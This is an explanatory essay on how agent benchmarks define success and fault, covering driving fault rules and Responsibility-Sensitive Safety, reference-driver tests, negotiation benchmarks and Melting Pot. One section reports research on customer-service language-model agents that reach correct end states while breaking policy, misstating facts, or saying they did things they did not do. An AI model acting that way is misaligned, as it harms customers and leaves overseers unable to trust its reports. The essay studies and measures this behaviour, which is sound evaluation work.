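BehaviorBench ends a run as soon as the tested car touches another road user. A car that somebody else hits on the way therefore never reaches its goal, so its "goal reached" value is 0 and it gets the same score as a car that caused its collision. The headline score thus works as an outcome criterion, although the fault rule is still used to count at-fault collisions separately. In nuPlan, by contrast, a collision that was not the car's fault leaves the collision factor at 1.

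Counting all collisions and counting only at-fault ones can rank the same two systems differently. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained driving policies by letting copies of one policy drive among each other. Some versions also learned to stay close to a small sample of human driving. The team then put each policy among replayed human traffic:

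| Training | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Runs completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies only | 2.7% | 2.1% | 96.7% |
| Copies and 10 minutes of human driving | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Copies and 30 minutes of human driving | 2.0% | 0.7% | 96.8% |

The policy with ten minutes of human data has worse outcomes than the one with none, but its conduct looks better, although the margins of error on the two at-fault rates overlap. Its outcomes are worse because it had more collisions that were not its fault (2.5% of runs against 0.6%). One possible reason is that it learned to wait for others, and replayed traffic can easily hit a waiting car. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that some collisions with replayed cars are effectively unavoidable. The policy with 30 minutes of human data does better than the one with none on both outcome and conduct.

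### The same crash from the other side

ReactSim-Bench, the test of simulated traffic by Zhang and colleagues, uses a fault rule for the opposite purpose, to judge the surrounding vehicles rather than the tested car. The program counts a collision only if the vehicle that touched the tested car was at fault. Under the rule, that vehicle is not at fault if it had stopped or if the tested car was behind it. It is at fault if the tested car had stopped, if its front bumper touched the tested car, or if it had already left the road.

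Neither benchmark applies both rules to one crash, but their definitions allow a comparison:

| Event | BehaviorBench: the tested car | ReactSim-Bench: the other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The other vehicle runs into the back of a tested car that is keeping its lane | Not at fault | At fault |
| The tested car runs into the back of a slower vehicle | At fault | Not at fault |
| The two meet head-on, both moving | At fault | At fault |
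| The tested car changes lanes, and the other vehicle's front bumper hits its side | At fault | At fault |
| The other vehicle drifts over and scrapes its flank along a tested car that is keeping its lane | Not at fault | Not at fault |
| The other vehicle cuts in and brakes, and the tested car hits it from behind | At fault | Not at fault |

The rules agree on the two simple rear-end crashes. In a head-on crash, one driver has usually crossed the centre line, but neither rule takes into account which one did. Blaming both drivers is sometimes right, since both can be careless. When the other vehicle drifts over and scrapes the tested car, neither is blamed, even though one was plainly driven badly. ReactSim-Bench has no lane-change clause for side contact, so its count of the simulator's mistakes omits these scrapes.

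The two rules agree on the cut-in in the last row, but both are wrong. They are based only on the moment of contact, and the driver who cut in created the danger a second or two earlier. This limitation can also favour the tested car. If it cuts in five metres ahead of another vehicle, completes the lane change and then brakes, it is hit from behind and BehaviorBench does not count the collision as its fault. To judge such a case, a rule has to cover how the gap became so short.

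### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed such a rule in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines how much room a car must keep and how it must respond when it no longer has that room. A car that follows the rules may still be in a crash, but it should not cause one.

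For one car following another, the safe distance is:

*d* = max(0, *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*)

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car. The rear driver takes time *t* to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate *a* until then. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car may brake at a rate of up to *B*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The formula then subtracts the front car's braking distance, because that car also moves forward as it stops.

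Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 2 m/s², *b* is 4 m/s² and *B* is 8 m/s². Then:

*d* = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

Most of that distance comes from assuming that the rear car may brake only half as hard as the front car. If both brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance falls to 12.8 metres, so a car following at 20 metres breaks the rule under the first assumption but not the second. Who is found at fault therefore depends a good deal on the value chosen for *b*.

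RSS also sets a minimum sideways distance. A situation is dangerous when both the lengthwise and sideways gaps are too short, and each driver's duty depends on which gap became too short last. If the cars were already in the same lane and the distance between them shrank, the rear driver has to brake. If one car moves across into a space that was already too short, that car has to stop moving sideways. The car that cuts in at five metres is therefore at fault, even if it is hit from behind. It breaks the rule even if the driver behind stops in time, so RSS also identifies bad driving when someone else prevents the crash.

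*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that the lengthwise part of RSS is safe and optimal within a mathematical model of how cars move. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the wider promise that there would be no accidents if every car in traffic followed the rules. It adds that society has to decide where RSS draws the line between assertive and aggressive driving. This applies to *b*, which is how hard other people may expect a driver to brake.

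The RSS distance formula assumes that both speeds are known, so a car with a faulty sensor can keep the distance it calculates to be safe and still crash. It also assumes that no car brakes harder than *B*, which can be false if the front car hits a wall. RSS treats a breach the same whether it leads to a scratch or a death. And a car that stays in the garage follows every rule, so a test that uses RSS still needs an outcome criterion for reaching the destination.

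Preventability can also be a severe standard. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generated crashes and used three reference models of safe driving to decide which crashes the tested car could have prevented. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), 97.1% of the crashes were preventable, compared with 88.7% and 79.7% under the other two models.

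### Tasks completed by breaking the rules

Language-model agents have no bumpers, but they do have written policies, and a customer-service agent can reach the right final state while violating its policy. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, counted how often this happens. They ran three models on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench, four times per task, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. GPT-5 then judged the conversations on points that included:

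- whether the agent's actions complied with the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it really did what it said it had done
- whether it reported prices, dates and other data accurately
- whether it respected the customer's stated wishes
- whether it answered the customer's questions

Cao and colleagues call a run a *corrupt success* if it reached the correct final state but failed at least one of these six checks. Their stricter score multiplies the ordinary result by the six checks, each scored 0 or 1, so a single violation reduces the score to 0, as an at-fault collision does in BehaviorBench.

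| Domain | Model | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Share of successes that were corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| Retail | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Retail | Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Airline | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Airline | Mistral-Large-3 | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 scores higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on outcomes but lower when the score also counts conduct. A shop that chose between them by success rate would pick Mistral-Large-3, even though it makes up facts more often.

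"Corrupt" covers more than breaking rules. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain and sorted the violations. Actions that broke the policy made up 35% of the violations for GPT-5, 30% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 24% for Mistral-Large-3. Most of the others concerned what the agent said, such as misstating a refund rule, getting a sum wrong or promising a change and then not making it. Any of these can harm a customer, but some are more serious than others, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats them all equally.

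Agents still often broke the policy. Counting both failed and successful runs, GPT-5 complied in 91% of retail runs and 84% of airline runs, while Mistral-Large-3 complied in 50% and 36%.

These numbers depend on a language model's judgement. The manual reading confirmed 94% to 95% of the corrupt successes that the judge had flagged in the airline domain. Some of the false alarms were quibbles over wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". The manual reading could not reveal violations that the judge had missed, so the true shares may be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own conversations, which may have improved its figures, but hardly enough to explain its wide gap with Mistral-Large-3.

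The same reading turned up a few runs that counted as successes by accident. The simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried the action out. Presumably the agent should not have taken the action, and the correct result was an unchanged booking. Barres and colleagues saw the same slip in a retail conversation, where it kept the agent from making a correct change. A check of the final database cannot distinguish either case from an ordinary result, but a check of the agent's conduct would at least catch the agent that was about to break the rules.

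Cao and colleagues also found the opposite error, in which an agent failed despite acting legitimately. Some task definitions left out acceptable ways of handling the request. In such a task, a plain-language criterion could accept the agent's actions while the database comparison rejected them because it counted any change to the data as wrong.

### Criteria that the agent was never told

An agent can also fail because the instruction and the criterion don't match. Chu, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRUA*, let a coding agent, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 5, operate simulated robots by writing its own control programs. The agent received the task in words and had no access to the program that decided whether it had succeeded. The team examined 413 failed runs from three benchmarks and gave each one a main cause:

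| Cause | Failed runs |
|---|---|
| The instruction did not state the success criterion | 79 |
| The success criterion contradicted the instruction | 19 |
| The agent ran out of budget while coping with undocumented behaviour of the machine | 140 |
| The object or the force needed was beyond the machine's limits | 75 |
| The agent made an error of perception, control or waiting | 100 |

In 14 of the 79 runs, the agent had to open a drawer. It pulled the drawer out between 62 and 136 millimetres and stopped, but the criterion required more than 140. Whether a drawer is open at 62 millimetres is debatable, but at 136 the agent had opened it in the ordinary sense of the word, and it failed because the drawer was about 4 millimetres short.

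These failures involved no other actor, but the same thing can happen when there is one. A support agent may satisfy the customer and still fail because of a database field that neither of them mentioned. Hidden criteria can be acceptable, because an agent that knew exactly what the program measures could aim only for that, and a competent person doesn't need to hear every requirement. But the criterion should be one that a competent person would infer from the instruction, the written policy and the situation, and "open the drawer" does not imply a distance of 140 millimetres.

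The 19 contradictory runs are worse, because an agent that followed its instruction was bound to fail. They support no conclusion about the agent and belong with the invalid runs, although the test's designers, not another actor, made the mistake.

These mismatches can change a score considerably. They were concentrated in LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the positions of objects and the wording of tasks, where they account for 59 of the 104 failures. The agent succeeded in 87.0% of its 800 runs there, and excluding those 59 runs would raise the rate to 93.9%. The adjusted rate is probably a little too high, since Chu and colleagues analysed only the failures, and some bad runs may have passed under a loose criterion.

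## Whether a competent agent could have passed

An agent can fail a run in which every other actor kept to its specification, simply because the task was too hard for anyone. Before counting the failure against the agent, evaluators need to know whether it could have passed. That can mean three things:

- Passing was physically possible, so some sequence of actions would have led to success.
- Passing was possible with the information that the agent had or could have obtained in time.
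- A competent agent in the same position would have passed.

In the phone-support test, Barres and colleagues confirmed that every phone can be repaired, so success is physically possible. But suppose the SIM card is loose, the phone does not show this, and the customer cannot check the card. The agent could then succeed only by a lucky guess. If the customer can check the card, the agent has a way to find out, but a competent agent still might not have thought to ask before the customer lost patience.

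### Room to stop

Physical possibility is easiest to calculate in driving. Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026), in *Teach-to-Crash*, had two language models invent scenarios in which two other vehicles try to make a simulated car crash. After each collision, a program examines the tested car's last two seconds. It labels the collision avoidable if, at any sampled moment, the car had at least 5 metres of free space to one side, or a clear distance ahead greater than:

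*d* = *v*² / 2*a* + 1.5 metres

Here *v* is the car's speed, *a* is an assumed maximum braking rate of 6.5 m/s², and the 1.5 metres are a safety margin. At 20 m/s (72 km/h):

*d* = 400 / 13 + 1.5 = 32.3 metres

The formula leaves out reaction time. A driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react covers another 15 metres at this speed before braking, so needs 47.3 metres. A collision can therefore count as avoidable even though no human driver would have avoided it.

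Ghazal and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and treat the label only as weak evidence that a crash exposed a correctable fault. The label can be wrong in both directions. If a car has an empty lane beside it a tenth of a second before impact, the collision counts as avoidable, although no car can change lanes that fast. A car doing 20 m/s behind a van doing 15 m/s is 10 metres away two seconds before impact. That is less than 32.3 metres, so the collision counts as unavoidable if there is no room at the side. Yet braking gently, at 1.25 m/s², would have slowed the car to the van's speed in time.

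The two-second window also affects the result. A car at 60 mph needs 56.8 metres to stop by this formula but covers only 53.6 metres in two seconds. If it drives at a steady speed into a stationary obstacle, the program never finds enough room ahead, even if the obstacle had been visible for half a kilometre. At 48 mph, the car needs 36.9 metres and covers 42.9, so the program counts the same mistake as avoidable.

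Ghazal and colleagues used these two speeds as the tested car's targets. The share of their collisions that were avoidable was 39.8% at the higher speed and 80.3% at the lower one. For another scenario generator, ChatScene, the avoidable share rose from 23.6% to 78.7%. The window may explain part of the increase, although the share for a third generator, PAFOT, stayed at about 31%.

### When the right result is to decline

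In some scenarios, the agent cannot achieve the apparent goal or should not pursue it. For example, a customer may demand compensation for a flight that was never cancelled, or a seller's lowest price may be more than the buyer can pay. These scenarios are still solvable if the criteria count declining as a pass. If the criteria require an impossible deal, the scenario is defective and a failure is not evidence about the agent.

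An agent that does nothing can also pass when the correct action is to decline. If a program checks the compensation case by comparing the booking database before and after the call, an agent that never answered will pass, because the correct result is an unchanged database.

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TERMS-Bench, a price negotiation test with the same weakness. Each agent plays 1,800 episodes as buyer or seller, and in 600 of them the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so no deal is possible. An agent that always walked away would get all 600 right, or 33% of the test. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, correctly made no deals in these episodes, but it made a deal in only 52.2% of the episodes where one was possible.

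TERMS-Bench avoids the problem by scoring possible and impossible deals separately. It also counts how often an agent recognised that no deal was possible and rejected the offer, rather than letting the rounds run out. Evaluators of other agents could do the same, and could also test a do-nothing program to see what it scores.

Pairs of similar scenarios would also help. If a buyer can pay up to 60, a seller with a minimum of 58 and one with a minimum of 62 may behave almost alike. A buyer that closes with the first seller and refuses the second has kept to its limit without refusing everyone. It doesn't need to learn the second seller's minimum to decline, because it knows its own limit.

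### The reference-agent test

To learn what a competent agent would have done, evaluators can put a reference agent in the same situation and compare the results. A calculation of what was possible does not show this.

| Agent under test | Reference agent | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Passes | The failure is attributable to the agent |
| Fails | Fails | The failure is weak evidence against the agent |
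| Passes | Fails | The agent did better than the reference |
| Passes | Passes | The agent matched the reference in this situation |

Evaluators should also compare the agent with the reference agent on runs the agent passed. If they discard every scenario the reference agent fails, they also discard the runs in which the agent passed and the reference agent did not.

#### The competent and careful driver

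Driving law uses a version of this test. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, covers cars that can keep themselves in lane on motorways. In the text published by Lexploria, the system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that, for three types of motorway event, the regulation provides two models of a competent and careful driver to separate preventable cases from unpreventable ones.

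One of them, the Fuzzy Safety Model, describes a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react, brakes at up to 4 m/s² when the gap is too short for comfort, and brakes at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. The model is "fuzzy" because the response increases gradually instead of switching at a single boundary between safe and unsafe. Suppose the driver is travelling at 20 m/s when a car travelling at 15 m/s cuts in. The model sets braking at 4 m/s² if the car is 20 metres away, and at 6 m/s² if it is closer than about 5.8 metres.

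The regulation's competent driver needs about 48 metres to stop from 20 m/s, covering 15 metres while reacting and 33.3 metres while braking. This driver would hit a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, but the *Teach-to-Crash* formula would classify the collision as avoidable.

#### The rules of June 2026

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved rules for automated driving in general. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the central requirement in the January draft was that a system must not create an unreasonable danger and must drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

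The rules come in two versions with matching technical requirements because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under the 1998 agreement. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), which reproduces the forum's session reports, records that 12 parties, including China, the European Union, Japan and the United States, established the regulation by consensus on 24 June, with three countries abstaining.

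UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It falls under the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the regulation would enter into force in about a month, but in a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) still calls it a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the notice, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

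Both versions require a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Manufacturers must use it to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, but neither version defines that driver with a formula that settles every case. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) contrasts this approach with prescribing fixed test procedures. In March, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring of cars in service than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

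Manufacturers therefore have some freedom in how they apply the driver standard. A British proposal for the official guidance, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have them explain their method and allow for national differences. It mentions approaches based on a reference driver and on behaviour. A related proposal in the same document adds that no single approach is presumed better.

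This flexibility makes sense for a car that must handle city junctions as well as motorway lanes, since no existing formula covers both. But it also lets a manufacturer choose the reference that gives its car the best result, so assessors should ask for results under several references.

### Generating crashes that count against the car

*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* shows how much the choice of reference can matter. It presents CARS, a program that generates crashes and then checks whether a competent driver would have avoided them. CARS works as follows:

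1. Ten times a second, it scores the surrounding vehicles on 13 measurements, such as distance and closing speed, and picks the likeliest attacker. It switches to another vehicle only if that vehicle has come top five times in a row.
2. A model trained on recorded traffic controls the attacker. Further training rewards it for closing in on the tested car and hitting it.
3. After a collision, CARS replays the scene with the attacker's path unchanged. The tested car follows its original path too, but a reference driver can now brake. If the collision no longer happens, CARS attributes it to the tested car.

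None of the rewards listed in the paper measures whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash. CARS seems to produce avoidable crashes because its attacker moves plausibly and approaches gradually, which leaves time to brake.

On city streets, CARS produced 408 collisions. The paper checked them against the Fuzzy Safety Model, a Japanese model of a competent driver, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the distance rule from Mobileye. It ran the same checks on three other generators, and on CARS in two other settings:

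| Generator and setting | Attributable: Fuzzy Safety Model | Attributable: Japanese model | Attributable: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | Time in which the attacker's motion was infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city streets | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% | 0.04% |
| SafeSim, city streets | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT, city streets | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% | 73.08% |
| STRIVE, city streets | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% | 36.39% |
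| CARS, Chinese motorways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% | 0.00% |
| CARS, German roundabouts | 57.5% | 52.0% | 70.7% | 2.32% |

These figures show what share of the tested car's crashes can be used as evidence against it, not how often it crashed. An evaluator who counted every STRIVE collision as the car's failure would mostly be blaming it for crashes that the reference driver would also have had.

SafeSim's percentage is rough because only 13 of its collisions were attributable under the Fuzzy Safety Model, which implies a total of about 29. CARS still has a large lead, and its share of attributable collisions under the same model hardly changed when the tested car used either of two other planners (87.8% and 86.0%).

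The reference driver in the replay can brake but cannot steer, which may partly explain the lower figures on roundabouts. Braking usually resolves a conflict with a slower car ahead on a motorway, but on a roundabout vehicles approach from the side along curved paths, and a driver might do better to move over. Some of the 42.5% of collisions that the Fuzzy Safety Model did not prevent may therefore have been avoidable.

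If a driver who only brakes would avoid the crash while the attacker's path stays fixed, the crash was physically avoidable. Crashes that braking alone can't prevent may still be avoidable in other ways, so the attributable share is a minimum for the share that was physically avoidable.

### When reference drivers disagree

In 73.8% of the CARS collisions on city streets, all three references avoided the crash, and in 2.2% none of them did. For the remaining 24%, or about 98 collisions, whether a competent agent could have passed depends on which reference is used.

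No reference is always the strictest. Of the references, the Japanese model attributes the fewest CARS collisions to the tested car but the most Bezier-CAT collisions, while Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does the reverse. The references differ in how long they wait before braking and how hard they brake, and the effect depends on how the attack unfolds. Evaluators therefore cannot correct for a lenient reference by adding a fixed number of percentage points.

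At least one reference avoided the collision in 97.8% of cases, so those collisions were avoidable in the replay. The disagreement leaves open only how much skill and caution to expect of a driver.

An evaluator can choose one reference agent before the test and judge every failure against it. This gives a clear verdict on every CARS collision, but about a quarter of those verdicts would be open to challenge. Alternatively, the evaluator can call a failure attributable if every reference agent would have passed, excuse it if none would have, and report the rest as disputed. By this rule, 301 of the CARS collisions are attributable, 9 are excused and 98 are disputed.

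The better choice depends on how the verdict will be used. An engineer looking for faults loses little by investigating a disputed crash. An authority that wants to withdraw a car's approval has a stronger case if it relies on crashes that every reasonable reference would have avoided. In either case, evaluators should choose the references before the test, because anyone who has seen the results can pick the reference that gives the answer they want.

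### An optimal reference for negotiation

Negotiation has no standard as simple as braking in time. How much a buyer could have saved depends on the lowest price the seller would have accepted. When a language model plays the seller, nobody knows that price. TERMS-Bench solves this by specifying the opponent completely.

The opponent has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency between 0 and 1, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Formulas decide whether it accepts an offer, walks away or names a new price, and GPT-5.2 only puts the decision into words. The opponent may vary its messages, but it cannot depart from its role in a way that changes the price, as a simulated customer might.

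For example, suppose a neutral seller with a limit of 60 last asked for 100. The seller gives up a fraction of the 40 between its asking price and its limit, and that fraction is 0.12 plus 0.28 times its urgency. With an urgency of 0.5, the fraction is 0.26 and the next price is 89.6, plus or minus random noise. If the buyer has just made a large concession, the seller gives up less. The seller never accepts a price below its limit. Above the limit, it is more likely to accept if the price is good, its urgency is high or the deadline is near.

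Because these rules are known, Zhang and colleagues can compute a reference policy with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last round to find the action with the highest expected gain at every point. The policy starts with probabilities for the opponent's hidden traits and updates them after every move. Unlike the agents, it has the simulator's formulas and receives the opponent's tone as data instead of having to read it from a message, but it still has to infer the price limit, as they do. It is optimal only against this simulator and does not represent an ideal human negotiator.

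The main score is the share of the available gain that the agent wins. If a buyer can pay 100 and the seller will go down to 60, there are 40 to divide. A buyer who pays 70 gains 30 and scores 0.75, and a buyer who misses the deal scores 0. These are the results for some of the 13 models, and for a simple program that gives up 30% of its remaining room with every offer:

| Agent | Deals made when possible | Share of available gain | Share of the reference policy's gain |
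|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.694 | 76.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.686 | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.606 | 66.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.522 | 56.6% |
| Simple program | 99.9% | 0.387 | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.189 | 22.2% |

If making a deal were the criterion, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro would rank first among the models, tied with a program that ignores what its opponent does. The other columns show how much it conceded to get those deals.

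Comparisons with the reference policy and the simple program do not show whether a model failed. Every model fell well short of the reference policy, so a criterion that required matching it would fail them all. The reference policy shows the best possible result, but evaluators still have to decide how far below it a competent negotiator may fall. The simple program suggests a minimum, since an agent that does worse than a fixed rule can hardly count as competent.

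Of the 13 agents, only Qwen3.6-Plus made a deal in the impossible episodes, and it did so in one episode (0.17%). GLM-5.1 sometimes went beyond its own price limit in these episodes but still ended without a deal, so checking only for a deal would have missed the mistake.

#### Why an agent fell short

TERMS-Bench also looks for the cause of each agent's shortfall. The agent negotiates under three conditions. It first works from the prices and messages alone. It then receives the correct probabilities for the opponent's traits, and finally the traits themselves. Comparing the average gains divides the shortfall into three parts:

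- *Inference* is the improvement from receiving the correct probabilities.
- *Uncertainty* is the further improvement from learning the actual traits.
- *Control* is the gap that remains between the fully informed agent and the reference policy.

Suppose an agent gains 20 on its own, 21 with the probabilities and 26 with the traits, while the reference policy gains 30. The shortfall of 10 consists of 1 for inference, 5 for uncertainty and 4 for control. For four of the models, the shares were:

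| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |

GPT-4o-mini hardly improves when given full information about its opponent, and giving it the correct probabilities made it slightly worse, so its problem is using the information. Claude Opus 4.7's problem is inferring the opponent's traits. When given them, it does better than the reference policy, which still has to infer them.

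That last result shows that the uncertainty share measures more than the agent's mistakes. Even a perfect negotiator would gain from learning the other side's limit, so the share combines poor decisions under uncertainty with the value of information that nobody in the agent's position would have. The total shortfall is a better basis for judging the agent because the reference policy it is measured against also lacks that information.

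The agents also made poor use of the information they had. All 13 models won a smaller share of the gain when the opponent's tone revealed its stance than when the tone was neutral. Zhang and colleagues conclude that friendly messages led the agents to concede too much.

### Whose competence sets the standard

The legal standard is a competent and careful driver. This is a higher standard than an average driver, because the average includes people who are tired or distracted. But competence has no natural unit, so model designers have to choose a threshold. The Fuzzy Safety Model, for example, uses a reaction time of 0.75 seconds. With a reaction time of one second, more crashes would count as unavoidable.

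For customer service, the reference might be an experienced employee or another AI agent. An employee is expensive, and evaluators would have to decide how much experience to require. Another AI agent is cheap to run, but the standard changes with each generation of models. In the phone-support test, evaluators using GPT-4.1 as the reference would excuse many failures that they would not excuse if they used the much stronger Claude Fable 5. Evaluators who want to compare results over time need to keep an old reference alongside the new one.

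A human reference can also be too easy for a machine. In the example of a car doing 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle 40 metres ahead, a human driver with the regulation's reaction time needs 48 metres to stop. A computer that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes equally hard needs only 35 metres, but under the human reference it would still pass if it hit the obstacle. Regulation 157 partly addresses this. The same paragraph that forbids preventable collisions also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another, with no mention of human ability.

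An agent may lack an ability that people have. For example, a human driver may understand a pedestrian's wave that a car's software cannot interpret. Lowering the standard for that reason would be a mistake, because the pedestrian is in just as much danger. To judge whether a system is fit for use, testers should compare it with a reference agent that has the abilities the job requires. A reference agent with the system's own limitations is more useful for finding out which part of the system to improve.

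The CARS reference driver uses the exact positions and speeds from the simulator. If the tested car has to estimate them from camera images, it may fail because of poor vision, even if its decisions were sound. That is still a failure of the car as a whole, but it isn't evidence against the planner.

### What "the same situation" means

Replacing the agent with a reference can change what the other actors do. CARS prevents this by replaying the attacker's path, which gives the reference driver an advantage. The original attacker adjusted its course to hit the tested car, but the replayed one can't adjust to the reference and may miss if the reference slows down. An attacker that could still react might have hit the reference too. The 88.7% is therefore probably higher than it would be against a reactive attacker.

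Replaying a customer's recorded replies doesn't work in a conversation. If the reference asks about the SIM card, the next recorded reply may be about airplane mode. Evaluators have to run the conversation again with the same instructions for the customer and accept that the customer will say different things.

TERMS-Bench gives every agent opponents with the same hidden traits, formulas and stream of random numbers. The opponents respond to what each agent does, but by the same rules. This is probably the fairest meaning of "the same situation" for a test with a fully specified opponent. It can't be fully guaranteed when a language model plays a customer, because a small change in the agent's wording may send the conversation in another direction.

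Evaluators must also decide when the reference takes over. In CARS, the reference follows the tested car's path, and matches its speed until the braking begins. If the car was driving too fast or had just moved into a dangerous position, the reference starts with the same problem and may crash too, in which case the tested car is not blamed for a danger it created. For example, when a car has pulled out in front of a lorry and is across the lane, braking cannot prevent the crash, so the reference would fail as well. If the reference takes over while the car is still waiting at the line, it stays there and the lorry goes past. The evaluator does not learn how the reference would have handled the emergency, but has good reason to attribute the crash to the car that pulled out.

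## Which other actors the agent is tested with

A reference agent shows how the score changes when evaluators replace the agent and keep the other actors the same. The score may also change a lot if they keep the agent and replace the other actors. S(*a*, *o*) is the average score of agent *a* in runs with other actor *o*. A criterion such as "wins half of the available gain" is incomplete unless it specifies which *o* the agent meets and how often. The *population* is the set of other actors, together with each one's share of the runs.

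### Average, worst case and fixed opponent

There are three common ways to turn the scores S(*a*, *o*) into one number:

- The *average over the population* multiplies each score by that actor's share of the runs and adds the results.
- The *worst case* is the agent's lowest score with any member of the population.
- The *score against a fixed opponent* is S(*a*, *o*) for one actor chosen in advance.

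Suppose two buying agents negotiate with three kinds of seller, each equally common. The scores, which are invented, give the share of the available gain that the buyer wins:

| | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Yielding seller | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Neutral seller | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Aggressive seller | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Worst case | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Fixed opponent (the neutral seller) | 0.50 | 0.55 |

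Buyer A is better on average, but Buyer B is better under the other two rules. The average also depends on the mix of sellers. If half the sellers are aggressive and a quarter are of each of the other two kinds, Buyer B has the higher average, 0.488 to 0.475.

The average makes sense when the agent will meet many partners who don't adapt to its weaknesses. It should weight each type of partner by how common that type is expected to be in real use. The worst case matters more when partners can learn. Once sellers discover that Buyer A gives in to aggression, more of them will be aggressive, and the old weights no longer apply. But a single impossible opponent, such as a seller who refuses every offer, gives every agent a worst-case score of zero. A worst-case criterion should therefore include only partners with whom a competent agent could succeed.

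An agent's average result across opponents can hide a serious weakness against one of them. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five language models haggle over goods listed on Craigslist and Amazon. In a third of the negotiations, the seller's lowest acceptable price was above the buyer's highest, so any deal meant a loss for at least one side. As a seller, GPT-4.1 accepted a loss in 2.3% of these negotiations, averaged over five opponents. Against OpenAI's o3 the rate was 11.5%, which accounts for the whole average, so the rate against the other four was zero. If the success criterion were a rate of at most 5%, GPT-4.1 would meet it on average but not against o3.

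### Melting Pot

Agents that learn by playing together get used to one another's habits and may do badly with anyone else. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for this problem. Each test scenario combines a *substrate*, which is the physical part of a game, including its map, objects and rules, with a *background population* of players that the tested agents have never met.

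One substrate is Clean Up, in which players earn rewards by harvesting berries. The berries grow badly if the river gets too dirty, so somebody has to clean it, but each player would rather harvest. A test works as follows:

1. Developers train a group of agents on the game, by any method and for as long as they like. The agents may learn to share the cleaning among themselves.
2. Evaluators give some of the places in the game to agents from this group, called the *focal population*, and the rest to background players. Developers may not train their agents with the background players.
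3. Everyone plays, and the focal agents get no further training.
4. The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, which is the average reward of the focal players.

For *m* focal players with expected rewards *R*₁ to *R*ₘ, the score is:

focal per-capita return = (*R*₁ + … + *R*ₘ) / *m*

The focal per-capita return is the mean reward of the focal players only. If five focal players earn 14, 12, 10, 8 and 6, and two background players earn 3 and 1, the return is 50 / 5 = 10.

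Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain in *Melting Pot 2.0* why the total reward of all players (54 for the seven players here) can't measure success across the whole suite. Some of the games are zero-sum, meaning that every point one player gains is a point another loses, so the total is always zero however well the focal players do. In other games, the total would also credit the focal players with rewards that the background players earned by their own skill.

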